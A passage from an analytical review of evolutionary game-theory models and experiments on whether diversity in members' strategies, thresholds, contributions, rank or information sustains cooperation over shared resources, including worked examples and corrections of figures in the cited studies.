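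The same reasoning applies to groups stuck in defection. When nobody intends to contribute, a few accidental contributions may be enough to persuade the most willing member to contribute, which makes it easier to persuade the next. With a longer horizon of H = 50 and perfect information, groups of 10 to 77 members can be stable in either cooperation or defection. With some noise, those with fewer than 40 members eventually settle on cooperation and larger ones on defection. Varying the members' thresholds around the same average does not change these sizes, but it makes small groups leave defection sooner and large groups stop cooperating sooner.

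Distinct subgroups, by contrast, can bring a group to full contribution in stages. Huberman and Glance simulated twelve members in three subgroups, with thresholds of 0.13, 0.47 and 0.80, and errors in 2 per cent of attempts. The subgroups began contributing one after another until everyone did. If all twelve had the average threshold of 0.47, the change would start only if at least six contributed by accident at the same moment, and the chance of that is about 1 in 19 million at any one observation. In the divided group, two accidental contributions are enough to persuade the most willing subgroup, which has a 2.3 per cent chance of happening. Once four members contribute, two accidents raise the apparent number to six, enough to persuade the second subgroup, and once eight contribute, two accidents raise it to ten, enough to persuade the third.

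Other combinations of subgroups can make defection more likely. In another simulation, Huberman and Glance combined six willing contributors with six reluctant ones, and the whole group ended up contributing about as often as it ended up defecting. They say that a uniform group would usually have defected. However, the uniform group's threshold was 0.57, while the mixed group's average was close to 0.5, which may explain part of the difference.

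### Does diversity stabilise cooperation or shorten it?

These results conflict with the claim that diversity protects cooperation. Varied triggers help in the harvesting model because some residents respond early to a greedy mutant, but in Huberman and Glance's model, early responses bring cooperation down.

Two differences between the models explain much of the disagreement. Players in the harvesting model observe without error, whereas group members in Huberman and Glance's model constantly respond to errors. Extra harvesting also dies down by itself, but a member who stops contributing gives the others a reason to stop too, and they may not start again for a very long time.

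Itao and Kaneko measure a mutant's gain, whereas Huberman and Glance measure how long a group stays in one state, using a model with no mutants or reproduction. A group could therefore deter cheats well and still be prone to collapse by chance. For now, the claim that diversity protects cooperation should be limited to groups whose members have accurate information and whose responses die down on their own. Adding observation errors to the harvesting model would show how much accurate information matters.

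### More levels of contribution

Players can also have more choice about how much to give. This affects which strategies can resist invasion, although it is not strategic diversity.

Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin (2016), in *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, analysed repeated games between two players drawn from a population of N. Both players choose a contribution in each round, and r lies between 1 and 2. A player's strategy sets the probability of each choice given both players' choices in the previous round.

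Suppose that residents use only two levels, a high one, C2, and a low one, C1, with which they punish. A cooperative strategy of this kind that resists every possible invader, including those who can contribute any amount, exists if and only if

C1/C2 < (r − 1) / (r/2 + 1/(N − 2))

For r = 1.5 and N = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.751, or about 0.67. Residents who normally give 100 must therefore be able to cut their contribution to 66 or less. The limit is 0.33 at r = 1.2 and 0.89 at r = 1.8, so a milder punishment is enough when the return is higher. In a population of only ten, the limit at r = 1.5 falls to 0.57. Two contribution levels can thus be enough to defend cooperation against invaders with many more levels.

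The drawback of having many levels is that wasteful strategies can be robust too. With r = 1.5, residents who normally give 10 and punish by giving 6 meet the condition just as well as residents who give 100 and punish by giving 60. Every pair of levels that meets it has a robust strategy, and the number of such pairs is at least roughly

0.67 × d(d + 1)/2

when there are d + 1 equally spaced levels, starting from zero. For d = 100, this gives about 3,400, although Stewart and colleagues print 3,600. Counting the pairs one by one also gives 3,400. Of these, 67 include the highest level and so produce the most public good possible, which leaves more than 3,300 that do not. The error does not affect their argument that an evolving population has many places to get stuck.

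To see how often this happens, they simulated populations of 100 players with either two contribution levels, 0 and 1, or eleven levels from 0 to 1. At low returns, players with eleven levels evolved higher payoffs because they had more ways to sustain at least some cooperation. At high returns, populations with two levels evolved to contribute the maximum, while those with eleven often contributed less and earned roughly 10 per cent less. These are two-player games, so they don't show how a larger group would behave.

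### Contributions of different sizes

Players may also differ in how much they give when they contribute. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Flores, Vainstein and colleagues, 2023) simulates 10,000 players on a square grid, where each player's payoff comes from a group made up of the player and its four neighbours. A player occasionally compares payoffs with a neighbour and may copy both the neighbour's decision to contribute and the amount.

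When all contributors give the same amount, that amount affects whether they can survive among defectors. Those who give about 0.4 need an r of at least 4.3, those who give 1 need about 4.58, and those who give 2 need about 4.8. Larger contributions widen the differences in payoff, so players copy the more successful neighbour more reliably. On this grid, contributors do best when copying is somewhat random.

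Flores and colleagues then mixed players who give 0.5, 1 or 2. At r = 4.77, an isolated cluster of players giving 2 died out, but a similar cluster survived beside players giving 0.5. The large contributors replaced some of the small ones and reduced the total number of contributors. Flores and colleagues compare this to parasitism, although the large contributors give more than the players they replace.

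Whether the mixture is an improvement depends on which uniform population it is compared with. For r below 5, it had more contributors than a population in which every contributor gives 2, but fewer than one in which every contributor gives 0.5. The harvesting model has the same problem, because diversity looks better when the uniform group follows a poorly chosen rule. The number of contributors is also an imperfect measure of success. One player who gives 2 provides as much as four who give 0.5, so a mixed population could have fewer contributors and still produce more of the good.

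The result also depends on the grid. On a triangular grid, where each player has six neighbours, many of whom neighbour each other, the return that contributors need falls steadily as their contribution rises. Flores and colleagues report that mixing contributions can have no effect on some grids.

### Unequal numbers of partners

In most communities, some people belong to many more groups than others. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) describes a model by Santos and colleagues in which a player with k partners takes part in k + 1 games, one centred on that player and one centred on each partner. Contributors either give a fixed amount to each game or divide a fixed total among their games. Unequal numbers of partners promoted cooperation in both versions, especially when contributors divided a fixed total.

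For example, suppose a well-connected player, or hub, has ten partners who are connected only to the hub. The hub plays in eleven games and each partner in two. If r = 1.5 and all ten partners contribute, the hub's payoffs are as follows.

| Cost of contributing | Hub contributes | Hub holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every game | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 in total, divided among the games | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Withholding its contribution raises the hub's payoff by 61 per cent if contributors make a separate contribution to each game, but by only 7 per cent if they divide a fixed total among the games. In both versions the hub earns far more than its partners, so they are likely to copy it. If the hub withholds and its partners copy it, nobody contributes any more and its payoff falls to zero, whereas a hub that contributes keeps its high payoff when copied and so continues to be copied.

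*Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) likewise reports that dividing a fixed total cost across games strongly favours cooperation on scale-free networks, where a few players have very many partners. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco tested the two cost rules in games between pairs of players on networks of 1,000. When everyone had the same number of partners, defectors won under both rules at every return that posed a dilemma. On scale-free networks with a fixed cost per game, cooperation spread once enough players had adopted it. When contributors divided a fixed total instead, cooperation had the advantage at almost any starting level. With many partners per player, only the combination of a scale-free network and divided costs sustained cooperation.

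The benefit depends on several features of these models. Hubs have high payoffs partly because they play more games, which is less of an advantage if taking part is costly. In the example with divided costs, a charge of 0.45 per game would eliminate the hub's lead over its partners. The models also assume that a player's contacts determine which groups it belongs to. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) separates contacts from group membership by placing groups of fixed size within networks that vary in how unequally contacts are distributed. It reports that this inequality may then fail to promote cooperation, depending on the game and on how players update their strategies.

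Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, simulated players with interaction groups of different sizes and let some of them choose new groups during the game. Letting players switch groups made cooperation easier to establish, but cooperation declined when too many kept switching.

### Differences in rank and strength

Strong or high-ranking members may contribute because they have the most to gain from the group's success. *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict* (Gavrilets and Fortunato, 2014) models groups that compete for resources. A group's chance of success is its members' total effort divided by the total effort of all groups. Each member's effort reduces its own fitness, and its share of the reward depends on its rank. The effort that members make at each rank evolves.

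Members whose share is too small contribute nothing. In a group of n, the critical share is

1/n − (1 + b) / (nb[(n − 1)b + 2n − 1])

where b is the average benefit per member. With eight members and b = 1, the critical share is 11.4 per cent, only slightly less than an equal share of 12.5 per cent. Small differences in reward can therefore produce large differences in effort. In one of Gavrilets and Fortunato's simulations with eight ranks and a steep hierarchy, only the top three made substantial contributions.

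Contributors can have fewer offspring than free-riders. In groups of two with b = 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, members who share the reward equally each make an effort of 1 and have a relative fertility of 1. If one member receives 80 per cent of the reward, Gavrilets and Fortunato's equations imply that this member makes an effort of 2.11 and the other makes none. Their fertilities are 0.49 and 1.4 respectively, so the dominant member has only 26 per cent of the group's offspring. It would do even worse if it reduced its effort, because its group would then be more likely to lose to other groups.

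The hierarchical group makes a total effort of 2.11, compared with 2 in the equal group, which gives it an advantage in a conflict between them. If every group is hierarchical, however, the extra effort gives none of them an advantage. They compete for the same resources as before, and average fertility falls from 1 to 0.94. This kind of inequality can therefore help one group against its rivals while making the population worse off.

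Gavrilets and Fortunato found the same pattern when members shared the reward equally but some lost less than others by making the same effort, which is mathematically equivalent to a difference in strength. They also point out that more members would have to contribute if there were a limit to how much one individual could do.

The unequal roles in Gavrilets and Fortunato's model don't require members to carry different rules. Ranks are assigned at random in each generation, and every individual inherits instructions for every rank, so two members with identical instructions can behave very differently because one is dominant. The model shows that groups may benefit from unequal roles, but it doesn't support the separate claim that they benefit from members having different decision parameters.

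### Ability, search methods and information

A foraging game can distinguish three more kinds of difference. Twelve foragers vote on where to look for food and share what they find. Members can give up some of their payoff to inspect the possible places before voting, or leave both the inspection and the vote to others. Each additional inspector improves the decision by less than the one before, so inspectors and free-riders can coexist without punishment. If inspecting reduces a member's payoff only slightly, about four of the twelve inspect.

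In simulations of this game, the number of inspectors rose to five or six when members could differ in how many clues they checked. Inspectors checked fewer clues on average, so inspecting took less effort. The group usually found more food as well, but it could do worse when a good decision depended on weighing many clues together.

Access to two sources of information always increased the amount of food, partly because the group knew more. One source could account for 65 per cent of the variation in food between places, and the two together for 80 per cent. The benefit came from new information that different members brought to the vote, so it would probably disappear if both sources gave the same information.

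Mixed ability had no clear benefit of its own. Groups did better when some members were more perceptive than the standard forager and worse when some were less perceptive, but these changes altered the average ability as well as its spread. A fair test would keep the average fixed by pairing each more perceptive member with one who is less perceptive by the same amount, just as a fair test of σ keeps the average decision rule fixed.

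### How players change their minds

The effect of any of these differences also depends on how players revise their choices. In many evolutionary models, players copy others who are doing well. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that copying can limit cooperation no matter how much players differ in what they contribute.

Suppose eight players share a pot with r = 10. Each player gets back 1.25 units for every unit it contributes, so contributing raises its own payoff. But in any given round, players who contribute nothing receive the same share of the pot as those who contribute, so they have higher payoffs. Players who copy the most successful will therefore tend to stop contributing, even though stopping makes them worse off.

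Foster and colleagues show that, under such copying rules, at most half the players contribute on average in the long run. The proof requires that every player who holds back earns more than every contributor, and that random switches between contributing and holding back are equally likely in both directions. They tested 56,000 combinations of settings with two common copying rules, and the average share of contributors never exceeded one half.

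The limit does not apply to introspection, where players compare their payoff with what they would have earned by making the other choice. Under this rule, more than half the players contributed in 90 per cent of the settings with r greater than N, and in none of those with r below N. Leaving out random changes of mind, a player whose possible contribution is a contributes with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βa(r/N − 1)))

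where β measures how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. Foster and colleagues conclude that larger contributions encourage cooperation when r is greater than N and discourage it when r is smaller.

The formula also shows what happens when contributions become more unequal but their average stays the same. The next table compares two players who can each give 2.5 with a pair in which one can give 1 and the other 4, at β = 2.

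| Return to a player per unit given (r/N) | Possible contributions | Average chance of contributing | Share of the possible total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 78% | 78% |
| 1.25 | 1 and 4 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 1 and 4 | 25% | 17% |

Players with more at stake choose the option with the higher payoff more reliably. When contributing has the higher payoff, inequality therefore lowers the average chance of contributing but increases the size of the public good. When it has the lower payoff, inequality raises the average chance of contributing but reduces the size of the public good. Counting contributors and measuring the public good could lead to opposite conclusions about the same group.

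The ceiling on copying is consistent with the results from networks, because Foster and colleagues prove it for a single population in which everyone shares one pot. On a network, contributors surrounded by other contributors can earn more than defectors elsewhere, so the first requirement of the proof fails. That requirement can also fail when there are many separate groups, as in the harvesting model, because members of a restrained group can have higher fitness than greedy players in a ruined one.

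### When each kind of difference helps or harms

Of these differences, variation in members' thresholds is the closest to σ in the harvesting model, because both describe how decision rules vary around a common average. It is also the clearest evidence against treating diversity as a general source of stability. Results about partners, rank and information concern the circumstances in which people decide, so they apply to strategic diversity only if those circumstances lead people to adopt different rules.

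| What differs | Helps when | Harms or does not help when |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds scattered around one average | A group small enough to sustain contributions is stuck without them | A group too large to sustain contributions is still making them |
| Thresholds of distinct subgroups | The willing start early and bring the next subgroup within reach | Reluctant members drag the willing ones down |
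| Number of contribution levels | Returns are low | Returns are high and players settle for too little |
| Size of contribution, if players copy it | The uniform alternative is a poorly chosen amount | The uniform alternative is the best amount |
| Number of partners | Contributors divide a fixed cost and partners copy hubs | Taking part is costly, or contacts do not determine groups |
| Rank or strength | A group competes with more equal groups | All groups are equally hierarchical and the extra effort cancels out |
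| Search methods | Cheap methods are good enough | Good decisions depend on many clues |
| Information | Members bring clues that others lack | Sources overlap or too few members inspect |

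## Where diversity comes from and whether selection keeps it

Evolution may not preserve a mixture of rules even if it helps the group, because individuals pass on only their own rules. Suppose a group of five in a population of 500 has a good combination of rules, and each member leaves one offspring. If the offspring regroup at random, the chance that the five offspring all end up in the same group is about 1 in 2.6 billion. Selection keeps different rules in a population only if it favours the individuals who carry them.

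### Selection between groups and within them

The Price equation, which George Price published in the 1970s, separates the effect of differences between groups from the effect of differences within them. *The Price Equation Program* gives a form that suits groups with two types of member:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p is the share of one type in a group, p̄ is that share in the whole population, and w is the group's fitness relative to the average group. Δp is the change in the type's share within its group. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if groups with more of the type have higher fitness. The last term is the average change within groups, weighted by group fitness.

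The steady-harvest arithmetic of the harvesting model gives an example. Restrained players harvest in a third of the steps, greedy players harvest in half of them, and nobody responds to greed. In half the groups, all five members are restrained, and each group's total fitness is 0.980. The other groups each have four restrained members and one greedy one, which happens to bring harvesting to its best frequency, and each group's total fitness is 1.000. The varied groups do better, but within them the greedy player has a fitness of 0.273 and each restrained player only 0.182.

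Greedy players start at 10 per cent of this population. Their share rises by 0.1 percentage points because varied groups have higher fitness, and by 3.7 points because greedy players have an advantage over their group-mates. Almost all the change comes from selection within groups, which does not stop at the best mixture. The next table repeats the calculation for randomly formed groups of five.

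| Greedy players in the population | Change from selection between groups (points) | Change from selection within groups (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.05 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| 50% | −1.9 | +8.2 | +6.3 |
| 90% | −2.3 | +3.2 | +0.9 |

Once greedy players are common, groups with fewer of them do better, but that advantage never outweighs the one greedy players have within their groups, so greedy players still take over.

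Punishment by overuse can reverse the outcome by strengthening selection between groups. When three residents punish a lone greedy mutant in this way, the between-group term is negative and about three times as large as the within-group term, so the mutant's line declines.

The equation is a form of accounting, and its terms do not always identify causes. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* formally defines group selection as the between-group covariance. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, review 94 studies and caution that such a term alone does not establish the level at which selection acts. For example, if some fishers had richer private ponds, groups with more of these fishers would have higher average fitness even though no fisher affected any other.

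### Random regrouping makes groups alike

When groups of M players form at random, the variance among group averages is only 1/M of the variance among individuals. If half of a population is greedy, the greedy share of a group typically differs from 50 per cent by about 22 points in groups of five, 11 points in groups of twenty and 6 points in groups of sixty-four. The rest of the variance lies within groups, where greedy players have the advantage.

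Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2021), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, derive a simple form of the Price equation for weak selection. The expected change in a cooperative trait is approximately

sₐvₐ − s_w v_w

where vₐ and v_w are the variances between and within groups. The coefficient sₐ measures how much a group gains from more of the trait, and s_w measures how much an individual loses relative to its group-mates. With random regrouping, v_w is M − 1 times vₐ. The group's gain must therefore be more than 4 times the individual's loss in groups of five, and more than 63 times in groups of sixty-four.

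Grouping players differently can reverse the direction of selection. In the example where half the population is greedy, random grouping raises the greedy share to 56 per cent in one generation. If greedy players were grouped only with each other, it would fall to 38 per cent.

Takeuchi and colleagues model lasting groups, in which offspring stay in their parent's group and a group that grows too large splits in two at random. Their equations imply that, without selection, over 99 per cent of the variance in a population of 100 such groups of five would eventually be between groups, compared with 20 per cent under random regrouping. Lasting groups therefore make it easier for restraint to spread, but they can also reduce strategic diversity by making the members of each group more alike. Under the same assumptions, random regrouping leaves about a hundred times as much variance within groups.

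### Steady mutation

In the harvesting model, variation comes from copying errors with a standard deviation of 1 in both S and A. Around S = −20 and A = 17, one generation of errors spreads the offspring of a single parent as much as a σ of 0.05 or 0.06 would. Without selection, lines that separated four generations ago would differ enough in S to match a σ of 0.1. The model therefore produces moderate diversity whether or not groups benefit from it.

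Selection must be removing most of this variation. Without it, errors would accumulate in a population of 500 until S had a standard deviation of about 22, which is more than its typical size. Selection probably acts more strongly on the ratio S/A than on the size of the two weights, because a player who doubles both still waits when rich and harvests when poor. The variation that survives may therefore consist largely of differences in the size of the weights, whereas the σ experiments varied the ratio as well.

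Switching off mutation after the population has evolved would show whether selection maintains any of the variation in rules. Chance alone would halve the variance in about 350 generations, and selection against unusual rules would remove it faster. If two or more distinct rules persisted for much longer, selection would be keeping them.

Takeuchi and colleagues found that a higher mutation rate also favours cheating, because it speeds up evolution within groups relative to evolution between them. In earlier models of protocells, which are simple compartments of replicating molecules, doubling the size of a group had about the same effect as quadrupling the mutation rate. This relationship depends on the strength of selection and on whether the trait is continuous or has only two forms.

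A balance between selection among groups and selection within them can also create diversity. In the protocell simulations of *The origin of a primordial genome through spontaneous symmetry breaking*, selection between cells dominated when cells were small, and selection between molecules dominated when cells were large. Initially equivalent molecules took on different roles only at intermediate cell sizes, where neither kind of selection dominated.

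### One strategy splits into two

Selection can maintain diversity without a constant supply of mutants if each type does better when it is rare. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, show how a uniform population can divide into two such types. In their continuous snowdrift game, players meet in random pairs and each chooses how much to invest. A player who invests x with a partner who invests y receives

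B(x + y) − C(x)

where B is the benefit from their joint investment and C is the cost to the player. Yeast cells face a similar situation when they secrete an enzyme that turns sucrose into food for themselves and their neighbours.

EvoLudo, a set of online tutorials, works through the case in which both functions are quadratic, with B(z) = b₂z² + b₁z and C(x) = c₂x² + c₁x. A uniform population moves towards an intermediate investment and then splits if

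2b₂ < c₂ < b₂ < 0

For example, let B(z) = 6z − 1.4z² and C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x², with investments between 0 and 1. Small mutations bring the population to an investment of 0.6, where everyone gets 3.02. In that population, a rare player who invests nothing gets 3.10 and one who invests 1 gets 3.06, so selection favours both extremes. Over time the population divides into about 59 per cent who invest fully and 41 per cent who invest nothing. Neither type can displace the other, because each does better when rare. A lone investor gets 1.64 while the non-investors around it get nothing, and a lone non-investor gets 4.60 while the investors around it get 3.44.

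This diversity is stable, but it lowers the average payoff to 2.69, 11 per cent less than before the split. The average investment only falls from 0.60 to 0.59, so almost all of the loss comes from the spread in investments. The best uniform population would invest 0.93 and get 3.46. As EvoLudo notes, the evolutionary outcome has little to do with maximising the population's payoff.

The effect on equity depends on whether we compare average payoffs or payoffs within a single meeting. Both types average 2.69 over many meetings, but when an investor meets a non-investor, the investor gets 1.64 and the non-investor gets 4.60. Hauert (2007) calls the outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune" because such unequal contributions can cause conflict over fairness. Ito and Doebeli (2019) add a contest over how to divide the rewards and find that it makes splitting more likely, and that cooperators then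 tend to receive a disproportionate share.

A greedy and a restrained harvester would coexist in the same way only if each had higher fitness when rare, which is not the case in the steady-harvest example. Rules that lead players to harvest at different times might coexist, because a player who harvests when few others do finds more stock. Testing this would require pairs of evolved rules to compete over many generations without mutation.

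### Variation that makes it worthwhile to respond

Variation can also change which behaviour does best, even when the variation itself gives no advantage. One example is a prisoner's dilemma that two partners repeat for up to 20 rounds, ending as soon as either defects. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player's strategy is the number of rounds it is willing to cooperate.

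If everyone else cooperates for 10 rounds, a player who stops after 9 gets 32 points, compared with 31 for one who stops after 10. Selection therefore favours stopping slightly earlier than everyone else, until nobody cooperates at all. But if a third of the partners cooperate for 8 rounds, a third for 10 and a third for 12, the best plan is to cooperate for 11, which earns 30.7 points on average, compared with 29.3 for stopping after 9. The possible gain from a very cooperative partner outweighs the loss from an uncooperative one.

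A population that starts with universal defection can evolve high levels of cooperation when mutation maintains enough variation. Below a critical mutation rate, it remains almost entirely uncooperative. Cooperation evolves only if players interact repeatedly with the same partner, because a partner who has cooperated for several rounds is more likely than a random player to cooperate in the next.

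*Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation* (2010) argues that differences between partners make it worthwhile to choose carefully and monitor past behaviour, which in turn makes a good reputation valuable. If everyone behaved identically, a player who spent effort monitoring others would learn nothing useful. Monitoring can also help maintain these differences. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara et al.) analyses a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, and argues that social awareness favours differences in personality.

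In the harvesting model, attention carries no penalty, but a punishing response that nobody triggers could still be lost through drift because selection does not act on it. A steady supply of greedy mutants may help preserve it. This benefit comes from variation across the population over time and does not require members of the same group to differ in their triggers.

### Differences in how players see the game

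In most of these models, the researcher sets the amount of variation through a mutation rate or a σ. In Salahshour's (2025) *Perceptual Rationality*, the amount of behavioural diversity instead emerges from evolution in a public goods game. Players differ in how large they believe the cost and personal benefit of contributing are, and each contributes if the perceived benefit exceeds the perceived cost. These perceptions evolve according to the players' real payoffs.

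With a return of r = 3 in a group of five, each contribution costs 1 and brings its contributor 0.6, so a player who perceives these values correctly contributes nothing. A player who judges the benefit correctly but thinks the cost is only 0.5 will contribute, as will one who thinks it is 0.1. Because these two players behave identically, selection does not favor one over the other. Many different perceptions can therefore coexist, and Salahshour reports that their diversity follows a power law.

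In an extended version, players also take account of other people's perceptions. If A is the perceived benefit minus the perceived cost, B is the average of the same difference among the other members, and s between 0 and 1 is the weight a player gives to them, the player contributes when

(1 − s)A + sB > 0

A player with A = 0.2 in a group with B = −0.3 contributes if s is below 0.4 and otherwise follows the group and defects. The size of a perception now matters as well as its sign, because a strongly favourable one can lead others to contribute. Salahshour describes one type whose very favourable perception encourages its group-mates to contribute, although it gives almost all the weight to others' perceptions when making its own choice.

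Such types can coexist in proportions that keep shifting or cycle, sometimes complementing and sometimes exploiting one another. Diversity therefore persists in this model, but as with the snowdrift game, its persistence is not evidence that the group benefits from it. Salahshour concludes that diversity is often bad for the public good, especially when the temptation to hold back is strong.

### Spread-out teams in contests

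A theorem appears to give a more general reason for diversity. In *Diversity strengthens competing teams* (Rowlett, Karlsson and Nursultanov, 2022), each team assigns its members levels of ability whose average cannot exceed C. Members face randomly chosen opponents from other teams, and the one with higher ability wins. An earlier version, *The Strength of Diversity* (Rowlett, Karlsson and Nursultanov, 2021), proves that if a is the lowest ability allowed, a team is in equilibrium exactly when its members' abilities are spread evenly from a to 2C − a.

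Suppose the lowest ability is 0 and the average may not exceed 2. A team whose members all have ability 2 loses to a team with abilities of 0, 3 and 3, which wins two thirds of its matches. A team with abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 does not lose to either of them. Against this team, each extra point of ability up to 4 brings the same gain, so an opponent cannot gain by moving ability between its members. However, the spread-out team only draws with the team of equals.

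Rowlett and colleagues illustrate the result with a football club that pays 11 players a total of 400,000 euros a month and at least 20,000 each. The theorem implies salaries from 20,000 to about 52,700 euros. The paper gives the step between salaries as 3,636 euros, but the correct figure is 3,273, because steps of 3,636 would reach the top salary with only ten players.

This theorem concerns contests in which one team's win is another's loss, so if every team becomes more diverse, they all still break even. A shared stock has no opposing team, and its yield depends on how much its users take in total and when. Unlike those users, members of a team in the theorem do not affect one another. The theorem is also about ability, not decision rules. Its closest link to the harvesting model is that a spread-out team, like a group with varied triggers, has no single weak point for an informed opponent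 to exploit.

### How many groups restraint needs

Itao and Kaneko found that sustainable harvesting, which they defined as a total fitness above 0.3, requires at least about e^(0.23M) groups when group size stays fixed. When groups grow gradually, it requires only about M^1.5 groups.

| Players per group (M) | Groups needed at fixed size | Groups needed with gradual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 11 |
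| 20 | 99 | 89 |
| 64 | 2.5 million | 512 |

The two routes require similar numbers of groups when group size is about 20, and gradual growth has a large advantage only at larger sizes. The figure of 2.5 million is an extrapolation, since the simulations used between 10 and 1,000 groups and the fixed-size formula already reaches 1,000 at 30 players.

These thresholds concern restraint. They do not show whether diversity helped restraint evolve or whether diversity survived afterwards. Neither formula includes σ, and identical players can easily pass the 0.3 mark. Adding groups also enlarges the population, which changes how quickly chance removes rare rules.

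Itao and Kaneko explain the exponential law by the difficulty of finding good rules. If each player has a 1/γ chance of reaching the cooperative range, the chance that all M members of a group do so is 1/γ^M, so a population needs about γ^M groups for one to succeed. The fitted rate of 0.23 corresponds to a 79 per cent chance per player, which is high for a range they describe as narrow. The members' searches are also not independent, because a rule that succeeds anywhere can spread through the population.

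When groups grow gradually, players bring rules that already worked in smaller groups. In the main version, groups grew by a factor of √2 every 1,000 generations, and doubling every 1,000 generations or adding one player every 500 gave similar results. In the run that Itao and Kaneko illustrate, however, fitness declined as groups grew, and overharvesting eventually returned. Some of the advantage of gradual growth may also come from the longer run time, since growing from 2 to 64 players in steps of √2 takes 10,000 generations and the standard simulation lasts 3,000. Running the fixed-size groups for as long would make the comparison fairer.

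The laws also depend on how fitness is measured. When Itao and Kaneko used average catch instead of average wealth, the fixed-size threshold rose to about e^M, or 148 groups of five and 485 million groups of twenty. They print the same cut-off of 0.3 for both measures, although a group's average catch cannot exceed 0.25. With the original wealth measure, starting wealth of about 1 per player adds 0.004 per player to total fitness, which is 0.02 in a group of five but 0.26 in a group of sixty-four. If the simulations used this starting wealth at every size, large groups could come close to the cut-off while harvesting almost nothing.

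The derivation of the power law appears to contain a misprint. Itao and Kaneko state that the variances between and within groups are both proportional to N, the number of groups, and that random sampling reduces the variance between groups by a factor of √M, where M is the group size. The variance between groups could then exceed the variance within them only if N/√M > N, which is impossible for any group of two or more. Their next line, N/√M > M, gives the reported N > M^1.5, so they evidently meant that the variance within groups is proportional to M.

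Even with this correction, the argument does not produce an exponent of 1.5. Averaging over M random members divides the standard deviation by √M but the variance by M, so the condition would be N/M > M, or N > M². That requires more than 400 groups of twenty or 4,096 groups of sixty-four. And under random regrouping, the ratio of the variance between groups to the variance within them is 1 to M − 1 however many groups there are. The M^1.5 law is therefore best treated as a description of the simulations, and something else must explain why more groups help. One possible explanation is that in a larger population, a greedy player competes mostly with members of groups it has not harmed.

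## Experiments with people who share a resource

People bring their own strategies to an experiment, so researchers must identify each person's strategy before they can vary the spread of strategies within a group. Most experiments on shared resources measure or vary something else, such as intelligence, wealth or home village. They provide good evidence about how people manage a resource, but only indirect evidence about strategic diversity.

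### General and social intelligence

*The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* (Baggio, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which groups of four students collected tokens, worth 2 cents each, on a shared grid of 20 by 20 cells. Regrowth depended on how many tokens were left, and a group that cleared the grid had nothing to collect for the rest of the round. Players could exchange messages before each of the six 180-second rounds.

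After the third round, the growth rate halved for some groups and doubled for others. Players knew neither the growth rate nor that it would change. At best, each could collect 55 tokens per round at the high rate and about 36 at the low rate, or about a third less.

Baggio and colleagues compared the groups on general intelligence, estimated from college admission tests, and social intelligence, estimated from questions about what the characters in a short story were thinking. When conditions worsened, groups that scored high on both sustained their resource for longer and collected a larger share of the possible tokens. Groups that scored high on only one tended to exhaust the resource sooner. Baggio and colleagues argue that players with high general intelligence work out how to harvest quickly, but also need social intelligence to negotiate restraint when tokens become scarce.

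When conditions improved, general intelligence mattered more. Groups that scored high on it harvested closest to the maximum, and social intelligence brought no clear further benefit. Neither ability significantly predicted how soon a group ran out of tokens. That depended mainly on how the group had done in the previous round.

One supporting result is hard to interpret. Baggio and colleagues take a positive change in the harvested share to mean that groups harvested more heavily after the growth rate changed. However, the formula in their methods subtracts the later share from the earlier one, so a positive change would mean lighter harvesting. The result on how soon groups ran out of the resource does not depend on this formula.

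### High scores are not the same as varied scores

The experiment's title refers to cognitive diversity, which *Cognitive diversity and adaptability to (environmental) change* (Baggio, Freeman and Coyle) defines as "the presence of multiple and distinct mental abilities". By this definition, even a group of identical members is diverse if each member has both abilities.

The measures have the same property. Baggio and colleagues used each group's average score for general intelligence and its lowest score for social intelligence. The next table applies these measures to three invented groups.

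| Group | General intelligence | Social intelligence | Average general score | Lowest social score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical members | 28, 28, 28, 28 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 28 | 9 |
| Four different members | 24, 26, 30, 32 | 11, 11, 10, 9 | 28 | 9 |
| Two specialists of each kind | 33, 33, 23, 23 | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 28 | 5 |

The analysis cannot distinguish the first group from the second. The third group scores lower than both, although its members complement one another most clearly.

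Baggio and colleagues chose the lowest social score because they expected that one member who misreads the others would be enough to cause conflict. If they are right, variation in social intelligence is harmful, because a wider spread around the same average lowers the minimum. The only diversity they measured directly was ethnic and religious, and they included both as control variables.

Freeman, Baggio and Coyle published a larger follow-up in 2020. The research involved more than 500 student players over several years, according to Hyatt's *Anthropologist*, an article from Utah State University. The follow-up strengthens the case for the two abilities but doesn't test whether members should differ. Freeman's summary, that groups need both "poets and nerds", suggests combining different people, but the evidence again concerns groups that score high on both abilities, and four people who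 are each good at both would qualify. *Cognitive abilities and the resilience of common pool resource systems*, which describes a very similar experiment, credits the best harvests to a "mix of individuals" with high scores, but its other comparisons are between groups with high and low averages.

A later model, in *Harnessing the benefits of diversity to address socio-environmental governance challenges* (Baggio, Freeman and colleagues, 2022), does include representational diversity, the variety of ways in which members understand a problem. It calculates how much diversity a group needs from the complexity of the problem and the group's average general intelligence, so the figure does not measure how much the members actually differ. When the researchers fitted the model to the student groups, they estimated the social complexity of the token game at zero. By the model's formula, a student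 group in the middle of the intelligence scale needs a diversity of only about 0.5, compared with about 11 for a country, on a scale that goes up to 20. If the model is right, experiments in which small groups of students collect tokens are unlikely to show much benefit from diversity.

### Strategic types among Chilean fishers
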